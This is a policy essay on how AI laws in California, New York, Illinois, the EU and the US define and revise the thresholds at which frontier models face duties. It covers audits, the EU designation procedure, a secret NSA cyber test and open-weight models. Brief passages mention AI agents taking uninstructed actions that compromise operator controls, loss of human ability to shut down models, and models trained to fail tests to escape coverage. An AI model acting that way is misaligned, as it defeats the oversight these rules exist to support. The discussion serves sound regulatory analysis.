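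The argument about competitors is a good one, but it is a reason not to leave thresholds to companies. If a pause helps only when rivals pause too, the same rule has to bind them all. The state laws bind each company only to its own promises, so a company that promises more than its rivals still puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

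### The criticism of SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, that the law does not require the commitments to be adequate, that officials cannot update the law themselves, and that the state has no power to act in an emergency.

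The most serious objection is about quality. According to the group, a company could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Defenders can reply that the company would have to publish that position where customers, investors and insurers could read it. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so someone injured by the model might use the framework as evidence of carelessness. But publicity works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and people can sue for an injury only after it has happened.

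The group considered New York's original RAISE bill a better approach because it required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's final version repealed that text and largely adopted California's. It also dropped the audit requirement and some of the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and the office might use that power to require more specific frameworks.

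Without audits, the group expects California to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 makes tips more likely by protecting employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, and by requiring large developers to let them report concerns anonymously within the company. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees will have little to report if a developer's promises are too vague to be clearly broken.

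The group concedes that an active state legislature can update its own law, and it is mainly worried about Congress. It is broadly right about emergencies. SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already on sale. The company has to act only if it has promised to in its own framework.

### Auditing someone else's threshold

Illinois has dealt with part of the verification problem by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the law's biggest departure from the other two. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others,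 according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's provisions on frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor can do much of this without having set the threshold, by checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the right person approved the release, and whether the safeguards were on. These checks matter because a developer under commercial pressure may well skip a step.

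An auditor can correctly confirm that a company followed its framework even when the framework's procedure is bad. Suppose a framework sets the threshold at a 50% success rate and requires ten attempts, and a model succeeds three times. The company has complied, even though ten attempts are too few to establish that the model's true success rate is below 50%. If the threshold is a phrase such as "significantly help", the auditor has to interpret it or accept the company's interpretation. After 11 weeks of study, METR could not determine whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so an auditor would have had little basis for calling either answer a material deviation.

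Auditors may also have too little access. The Illinois law gives them "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it does not expressly let them run the model. Developers may require auditors to read documents on the premises and may restrict their notes. An auditor who sees only the developer's test results cannot tell whether better elicitation would have raised the scores.

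Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. Illinois has no licensing system for auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. An unfavorable report gives the Attorney General evidence that the developer did not follow its framework, but is not itself a violation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so officials in California and New York can use it as well.

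Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria where necessary, and to judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to private information and less reliance on what companies say. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how. They also propose that a non-profit body supervise the auditors and that the government approve its standards.

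A state could make developers' thresholds easier to compare without setting a legal threshold itself. It could require auditors to run one common set of tests on every large developer's models, alongside the tests in each company's framework. If two models scored the same and only one company had treated its model as dangerous, the other company would have to explain why it had not.

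## Designation by a public authority

Under the state laws, a company's own staff decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. The European Union and the US federal government also let officials decide. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies published criteria, and its decision imposes binding duties. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency for electronic surveillance, applies a classified test. So far, the director's decision leads only to an invitation to cooperate.

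### How the AI Act defines the most capable models

The AI Act's special duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It does not name specific dangerous capabilities, such as designing viruses or attacking computer networks. Whether the special duties apply to a model therefore depends on how it compares with the most advanced models.

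A model can qualify under *Article 51* in two ways. Suitable tools and benchmarks may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

In practice, models are identified mainly through the compute presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that later rules will specify the tools and benchmarks for assessing capabilities. Until then, developers must notify the Commission only if their model meets the compute threshold. A developer whose model matches the most capable ones with less compute may therefore have a covered model but no duty to report it.

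The model must also be general-purpose. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as the Commission's examples of chess and weather models, falls outside the rules however much compute was used to train it. A biological design tool that only predicts protein shapes would probably fall outside too, in which case the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was.

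### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that this will happen. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so it may hear about a model months before the model exists. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

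The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is not among the most advanced. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the leading models use twenty times as much. It could submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, to show that its model will be much less capable than the leading ones. The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, which would help this company.

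Filing an objection does not suspend the duties. A company cannot use safeguards as a defence, because the Commission considers that the risks of a model with filters still need managing. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision. A company whose objection succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

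The presumption will increasingly cover models that do not meet the definition. On the median forecast mentioned earlier, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP could reach 165 by the end of 2028, and most of them will not match the best models of the day. All will be covered by default, but many of their developers will have a good argument for being exempted. If 100 developers make that argument, the Commission will have to settle 100 technical disputes, unless it raises the threshold first.

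The guidelines do settle how the rules apply to later versions of a model, a problem raised by AISI's tests when a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a range that no model had finished before. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A covered model therefore stays covered when its developer improves it, and the developer has to keep assessing it.

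### Designating a model below the compute line

For models that the presumption misses, the Commission can use the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or related figures such as cost and energy;
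- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission must take these criteria into account, but the Act does not assign them weights or set a minimum score for designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Two of the criteria are based on the number of registered users, so they are a poor guide to open-weight models, because people who download a model and run it themselves may never register.

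The Act is also unclear about what a model must match to be designated. Article 51 requires capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. But Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to models "captured by the set threshold", which includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company used better algorithms to train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it might perform as well as a two-year-old model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would then be equivalent to one above the threshold but far behind the most advanced models, so the Commission could designate it under the recital's wording but perhaps not under the article's.

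A recital can't override an article, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. The European Commission seems to favour a broad reading. Its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software built around them.

The timing of the duties is fair to developers. If the Commission designates a model because it is equivalent to the leading models, the duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. If the developer failed to notify the Commission when required, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the developer may have to pay a fine. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a developer whose model is designated as equivalent to request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must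 also publish a list of covered models, subject to trade secrets, so customers and rivals can see where the threshold falls in practice.

### The four risks in the code of practice

The Act does not say which dangers developers must look for first. The code of practice does, in a list of four risks that every developer following it has to assess. The European Commission's text describes them as follows:

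- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they could do.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

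These risks determine what the developer of a covered model has to study, not whether the model is covered. The code names self-improvement as one possible cause of loss of control, and it lists automating AI research among the capabilities that may create risk. So if a company doubled its pace of research while keeping firm control of its models, that would not clearly fall under any of the four risks. However, developers must also search for other systemic risks, and they might have to report the acceleration as part of that search.

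For each risk, developers generally define their own tiers and explain which safeguards each tier needs. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. This resembles California's approach, but a European developer must give officials its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it.

The code is voluntary, and its text states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties. Companies that have not signed still have those duties, and the European Commission's list of documents that developers should file includes a report on how such companies intend to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose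 AI models*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

The AI Act's definition is relative, because it compares a model with the best models of the time. An absolute threshold compares it with a fixed level of danger. Imagine a hacking test on which a score of 60 means that a model can break into a typical company's network. An absolute rule covers any model that scores at least 60, and a relative rule covers any model within five points of the leader. The scores are invented:

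| Model | Its score | Best score that year | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, year 1 | 40 | 40 | Covered | Not covered |
| Leader, year 2 | 70 | 70 | Covered | Covered |
| Leader, year 3 | 90 | 90 | Covered | Covered |
| Cheap new model, year 3 | 70 | 90 | Not covered | Covered |

In year 1 no model is dangerous, but the relative rule still covers the leading model. Under the AI Act, its developer could try to show that the model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", but it is hard to prove a negative with any test. Covering a model that is not dangerous is a fairly small defect, because the leading models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. A relative rule also works for dangers the legislature did not foresee.

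The last row is more serious because the cheap model falls outside the rule only because its rivals have improved. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI has the same gap. The AI Act's compute presumption would cover the model if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer had instead used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil it from a larger model, the Commission would have to designate it, and would then face the dispute over what "equivalent" means.

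The code of practice uses a better comparison to lighten some duties. A developer can skip outside testing for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model and has no new features that would raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or predate the code, and the developer must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers therefore get lighter duties for a weaker model only if there is reason to think the stronger one is safe.

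A relative threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to investigate than for deciding which ones need safeguards. The EU partly avoids this problem by letting the tiers in each developer's framework determine safeguards, but those tiers don't apply to models outside the definition.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

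The rest of the scheme is voluntary:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

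The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners. The order does not set a date for release to the public, which could come much later. It states that nothing in the section authorises a licensing system.

The order left "covered frontier model" undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The service warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

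Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers who decline to participate could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal security resources. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray likewise describes the order as voluntary "in form".

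| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | NSA director |
| Test | Comparison with the most advanced models, using published criteria | Classified cyber benchmark |
| Effect of the decision | Binding duties | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Developer's means of objecting | Hearing, reasons, reassessment, appeal to the EU courts | None in the order |
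| Public list of models | Required | Not required |

### What has happened since August

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor reported that the government had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Politico that it would apply only to the top American models and exempt cheaper ones.

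If that is right, the American scheme, like the EU's relative standard, could miss cheaper models that are dangerous. It would also leave out foreign models, including the Chinese open-weight models that trail the leaders by only a few months.

By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide AI manipulation and corruption, and names the advocacy group Protect Democracy as a critic. In October, the Federation of American Scientists still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Little is known about how often the NSA has used its test, or on which models.

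On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so nobody has to decide which models are dangerous before it takes effect. But courts cannot enforce it, and it does not cover companies that did not sign.

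### Why the American test covers only hacking

The order gives no reason for leaving biology and self-improvement out of its test. One possible reason is that it assigns the work to agencies that specialise in computer security and, for banks, financial stability. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to protecting systems from outside threats.

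The order's remedy also suits hacking threats better than biological ones. The order creates a clearinghouse where companies and officials share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. If a model can find 500 flaws in hospital software, a month's head start lets engineers fix many of them before criminals get the model. A month would do little to prepare a hospital for a new virus, because the human immune system can't be patched like software. Lasting safeguards on the model are more useful against biological weapons.

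Self-improvement fits the order even less well, because the pace of research is a property of the whole company and a test just before release would come too late.

Federal agencies also work on other dangers, outside the order. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that the company Scale AI developed with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best were about 67% accurate. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. These results are useful evidence for a regulator, but a model with a perfect score would not become a covered frontier model unless it could also hack.

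In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without instructions. The agencies call a serious case an "SI control incident". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directs agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The definition requires "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an action doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into it, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. A legislature could use this definition for incident reports, since it separates propensity from misuse more clearly than the state laws do.

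### The directive on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government imposed a compulsory export-control measure that led Anthropic to halt access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 until July 1. The Congressional Research Service describes the measure as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". No threshold had been published, because the agencies still had seven weeks to decide what level of cyber capability should count.

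Security experts objected that the two models were not uniquely good. The strength of this objection depends on why the government restricted them. If it wanted to keep a rare ability from attackers, the objection is strong, because they could have used a rival's model instead. If it wanted to restrict every model above some level of danger, the objection doesn't justify exempting Anthropic, but it is a reason to restrict the rivals too. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the government could tell which purpose it had, or whether it was treating Anthropic like other developers.

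The government may have had a good reason, since it can learn of a weakness in a model's safeguards, or of an attack in progress, that it cannot safely publish. An emergency power that had to wait for a finished benchmark would also be useless against a new danger. A legislature can let officials act for a short time without a stated standard, provided that they then state one and apply it to comparable models. The 19-day suspension of access would fit within the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order.

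The directive also makes the June order look less voluntary. The order disclaims any new licensing power but leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. A company that declines to show the NSA its model knows that the government has recently suspended access to another model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply.

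### The case for a secret test and the case against it

Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training their models to pass it, or to fail it and so avoid coverage. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that chemistry questions, similarly, are useful only if models have never seen them. Publishing a hacking test could also expose real, unpatched flaws or reveal which attacks American intelligence considers feasible.

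Another defence, from Semafor's Reed, is that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new attack and defence techniques. On this view, secrecy is natural and the public is not missing much, because the science of certifying a model as safe doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason for the NSA to study models privately, but a weak one for basing a company's legal duties on the results, since outsiders have more reason to check the work if the science is that immature.

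Reed also gives the main argument against secrecy, which is that a hidden process gives the public little reason to trust the result. Governments don't approve medicines by secret methods or run secret car safety tests. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The agency has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks. It might prefer to keep a new software flaw for its own use when the public would be safer if the software's maker fixed it.

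For developers, the problem is planning. Suppose a company's model breaks into 70% of its practice networks, and the company believes that the secret threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The chance that the model is covered is:

(70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 60%

The company cannot tell whether to set aside 30 days for a review. It can ask, but it would have to show the government an unfinished product.

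Companies that ask often can also gradually work out a secret threshold, because each answer shows whether it is above or below a known score. If a company could submit versions that each halved the remaining range, five answers would narrow a 50-point range to about 1.6 points (50 ÷ 2⁵). The real benchmark probably has several parts and would be harder to work out, but a company that regularly talks to the NSA will still learn much more than a newcomer. A secret rule can therefore favour the large developers it is supposed to control.

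The government could avoid most of these problems, and keep most of the benefits of secrecy, by publishing the rule and hiding only the test networks. The rule would specify the type of network, the starting position, the token budget, the number of attempts and the success rate that makes a model covered. Developers could then build similar networks and estimate whether their models would be covered. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST launched a programme in July that tests models on withheld data, so the federal government already has experience of keeping test material private.

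Publishing the rule would show an adversary roughly what level of hacking ability worries American officials. But the public already knows that two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, so the rule would probably add little. If part of the standard must stay classified, an outside assessor with security clearances could check that part. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with the agencies and have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

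### Fair notice and delegated power

American law allows officials to act on secret evidence more readily than on secret rules. Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally cannot hold someone to a rule that it should have published but did not, unless the person actually knew the terms. The June order mostly avoids these limits because it imposes no duties on developers. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that thought the NSA had made a mistake could not sue under the order.

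The limits would matter if Congress attached penalties to the same test. Suppose a statute fined any developer that released a covered frontier model without safeguards, and only the NSA knew what "covered" meant. A developer that had never contacted the agency could break the law unknowingly, with no way to check. The simplest remedy is for the duties to start only after the NSA tells the developer that its model is covered, as the EU does with equivalent models. This would prevent punishment for unknowing violations, although developers still could not plan ahead.

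The developer would also need a way to respond to the designation. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made a company give up its wind farms on national security grounds. The court held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it. A developer facing designation could reasonably ask for the same, though an unclassified summary may not help much if the score and the threshold are both secret. Export controls offer less protection because the main statute exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and court review. If the directive on Anthropic's models rested on that statute, the company would have had few ways to challenge it beyond a constitutional claim.

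A separate question is how much of the decision a legislature may delegate to officials. The US Supreme Court requires Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has rarely found one missing. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" but gave no figure. A statute that required the NSA to cover models able to cause serious damage to critical infrastructure would probably be specific enough. Since 2024, however, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would need to state plainly that the agency may set the level.

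The test in the June order is not based on any such statute. The president told his agencies how to run a voluntary scheme, and a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked the 2023 one.

In the EU, the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself and may let the Commission amend only the non-essential ones. Adding a benchmark to show which models match the most advanced ones looks like a detail the Commission can handle. Replacing that comparison with a fixed level of danger would change which companies the Act is meant to regulate, and would arguably need a vote by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In its guidelines, the Commission stays within these limits by treating the level of high-impact capabilities as something that rises with the best models.

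## Revising the threshold and releasing models from it

Unlike the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, a fixed capability threshold doesn't adjust as models improve. Over time it can cover too many models. Perhaps only one model can break into company networks when the law passes, but two years later fifty can, and most companies have repaired the weaknesses those models exploit. The threshold can also cover too little, because new models may pose dangers the drafters didn't think of, and because once most models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer shows which ones need the strictest safeguards.

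American export controls on supercomputers became outdated in a similar way. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Later the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Changing the number would not have fixed this, so a law on AI needs to let someone replace the measure as well as the number.

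### Five ways to revise a threshold

A legislature can amend the statute itself, which is slow but produces a result that is hard to challenge in court. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to struggle in the new Congress, partly because lawmaking is incremental and the technology is not. An amendment also gives companies a chance to contest the rest of the law. SB 1047 lost its capability test after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and a law already in force would face the same pressure each time legislators tried to update it.

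An agency can usually revise a threshold sooner than a legislature can. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule applies. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically important rules, which typically adds several months and gives companies another opportunity to lobby. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute or set a deadline.

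An agency's rule is secure only if the statute clearly authorises it. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. They lost because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Since 2024, courts have had to choose the best reading themselves. A statute that lets an agency update a compute figure might therefore not let it switch to a capability test. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the accompanying $100 million cost threshold.

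The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts (rules that amend parts of a law) when the Act's thresholds and benchmarks need to change to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty to update the thresholds when necessary. It is less clear whether the compute threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements, which the article mentions, are a reason to lower it, but the growing amount of compute used by leading models is a reason to raise it. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

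Under *Article 97*, a delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. Companies that dislike a change can therefore lobby the Commission while it drafts the act, then lobby the Parliament and the Council. Those two institutions can only accept or reject the act.

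California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. This criterion favours compute thresholds, so the review is probably more likely to produce a new compute figure than a capability threshold. The legislature doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, but a regular review makes it harder for legislators to forget the problem.

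Finally, a law can force a decision on its threshold by giving it an expiry date. But if the threshold lapses when no decision is made, companies that oppose it only need to delay its replacement. SB 1047 avoided this by keeping the old compute threshold until the agency adopted a new one. The EU did something similar with the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which lasts five years from August 1, 2024. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*, that power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

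| Method | Speed | Legal security | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | Slow | High | High, since it can reopen the whole law |
| Agency rule | Months to years, or faster in an emergency | Good if the statute expressly allows the change, otherwise weak | Moderate |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after adoption, unless both institutions clear it sooner | Good for details, weaker for changes to the law's purpose | Moderate |
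| Annual recommendations | Slow, since the legislature still has to act | High once enacted | High, with lobbying of both department and legislature |
| Expiry date | Fast at ending a rule, but supplies no replacement | Clear until the date, uncertain as it approaches | Very high if delay ends the rule |

Giving an agency express power to revise the threshold, with the old threshold staying in force until a new one replaces it, looks like the best of these options for capability thresholds. Its main weakness is that a future agency could extend the law well beyond what the legislature intended, or narrow it until it covers almost nothing.

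### Limits on the updater

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect objections that companies may face sudden changes, that agencies may overreach, and that officials may not know enough to update the policy well.

To prevent overreach, they recommend a purpose clause, a sentence in the statute that limits what later revisions may do. Their example would let a regulator extend the law only to models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". This would stop an agency from using a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. In the United States, a precise statement of purpose would also make the statute easier to defend if the Supreme Court adopted a view that Justice Neil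 Gorsuch set out in a dissent. He argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details.

The word "or" makes the example fairly broad, though, because the best model in a harmless domain, such as translation, would qualify without posing any risk. "Substantially" also leaves open how much uplift is enough. A drafter who wanted the law to address danger could keep only the part about risk and specify the baseline for comparison.

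Arnold and Bernardo also suggest a clause telling the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. Under this wording, a model stays covered while the evidence is unclear. That is sensible for a duty to report, but a developer would have good reason to object to a duty to keep a product off the market.

To answer the other two objections, they want the statute to name a competent updater and give it money, data and access to experts. The statute should also specify which evidence the updater must consider, require reviews at predictable intervals, and give companies notice and a chance to comment. The updater needs enough staff to act between reviews, since the seven months between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one could have fallen entirely between two annual reviews.

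### How a model stops being covered

Laws contain much more about how a model comes to be covered than about how it can be released. One of the few explicit procedures for release is in the European Commission's text of Article 52, which lets a developer request reassessment six months after the EU designates its model and again six months after any refusal. The article provides no such procedure for a model covered by the compute presumption, even if the model was among the best in 2025 and is ordinary by 2028.

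Arnold and Bernardo propose more general exemptions. A law could exempt a model that has fallen out of use, or one that has not materially contributed to a given risk after months on the market. Drafters would have to settle who decides whether a model qualifies (the developer, an outside body or a regulator), whether the exemption is permanent, and whether it applies automatically.

A clean record is good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model carries a 5% yearly risk of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance that it carries none. If the model is on the market for six months without a disaster, the chance that it is the dangerous kind becomes:

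(0.5 × √0.95) ÷ (0.5 × √0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49.4%

The regulator has learned almost nothing from the six months. Good filters may also explain the record, in which case the model could become dangerous if the exemption allowed its developer to remove them.

Another approach is to remove models from the frontier category as regulators become familiar with them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with the American law on toxic substances, which requires manufacturers to get a licence for a "new" chemical, one not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for ending duties whose purpose is to learn about a model. It is a poor reason to remove safeguards, because a well-understood model can still be just as dangerous.

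It is hard to establish that a model has fallen out of use. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but someone could still steal the weights if the developer keeps them. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, no one can shut down every copy or reliably count the users.

### When anyone can download the ability

Cyber ability spreads quickly to cheaper and freely available models. Open-weight models trail the best models by about four months overall and by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to estimates. These are averages, so a particular ability may arrive earlier or later.

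The lag before a new ability appears in downloadable models is shorter than most procedures for revising a law. If an agency takes a year to write a rule in response to a new hacking ability, people will probably be able to download a model with that ability before the rule applies. An EU delegated act could spend three to six months just waiting for objections. Revision can therefore keep a threshold reasonably up to date over several years, but it is too slow to respond to each new model. Duties that have to take effect within weeks must already be in the statute.

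Once a model with a dangerous capability is free to download, restricting another one does little to stop attackers. But if legislators drop the threshold for that reason, officials will stop receiving test results and incident reports just as more people gain the capability.

One answer is to measure added risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do without it. Arnold and Bernardo would apply this to open-weight models, which they think have been clearly beneficial so far. The law would generally exempt these models, and a regulator could restrict them only after showing that they materially add to the risk in a specific category, that less burdensome measures are not enough, and that the restriction is narrowly tailored.

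Added risk is the right measure for a single decision about one model, but it can mislead a regulator who applies it to many similar models one at a time. Suppose there would be 20 serious intrusions a year if no free model could hack well, and 100 if at least one could. Ten free models can. Removing any one of them would still leave 100 intrusions, so each has an added risk of zero, although together they account for 80 intrusions a year. A regulator who assessed the ten separately would exempt them all. It would be better to assess similar models as a group, or to compare all of them with the tools available on a fixed date.

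The example also suggests separate rules for releasing weights. The first of the ten models accounted for the whole increase, and its developer could not withdraw it afterwards. A law could therefore require the most demanding review before someone publishes the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability, and much lighter duties for later models that add nothing new. For the first release, testers would need to remove the model's safeguards and allow for improvements that users might make over the following years. The burden would fall on the first developer, and a developer in another country could publish an equivalent model anyway.

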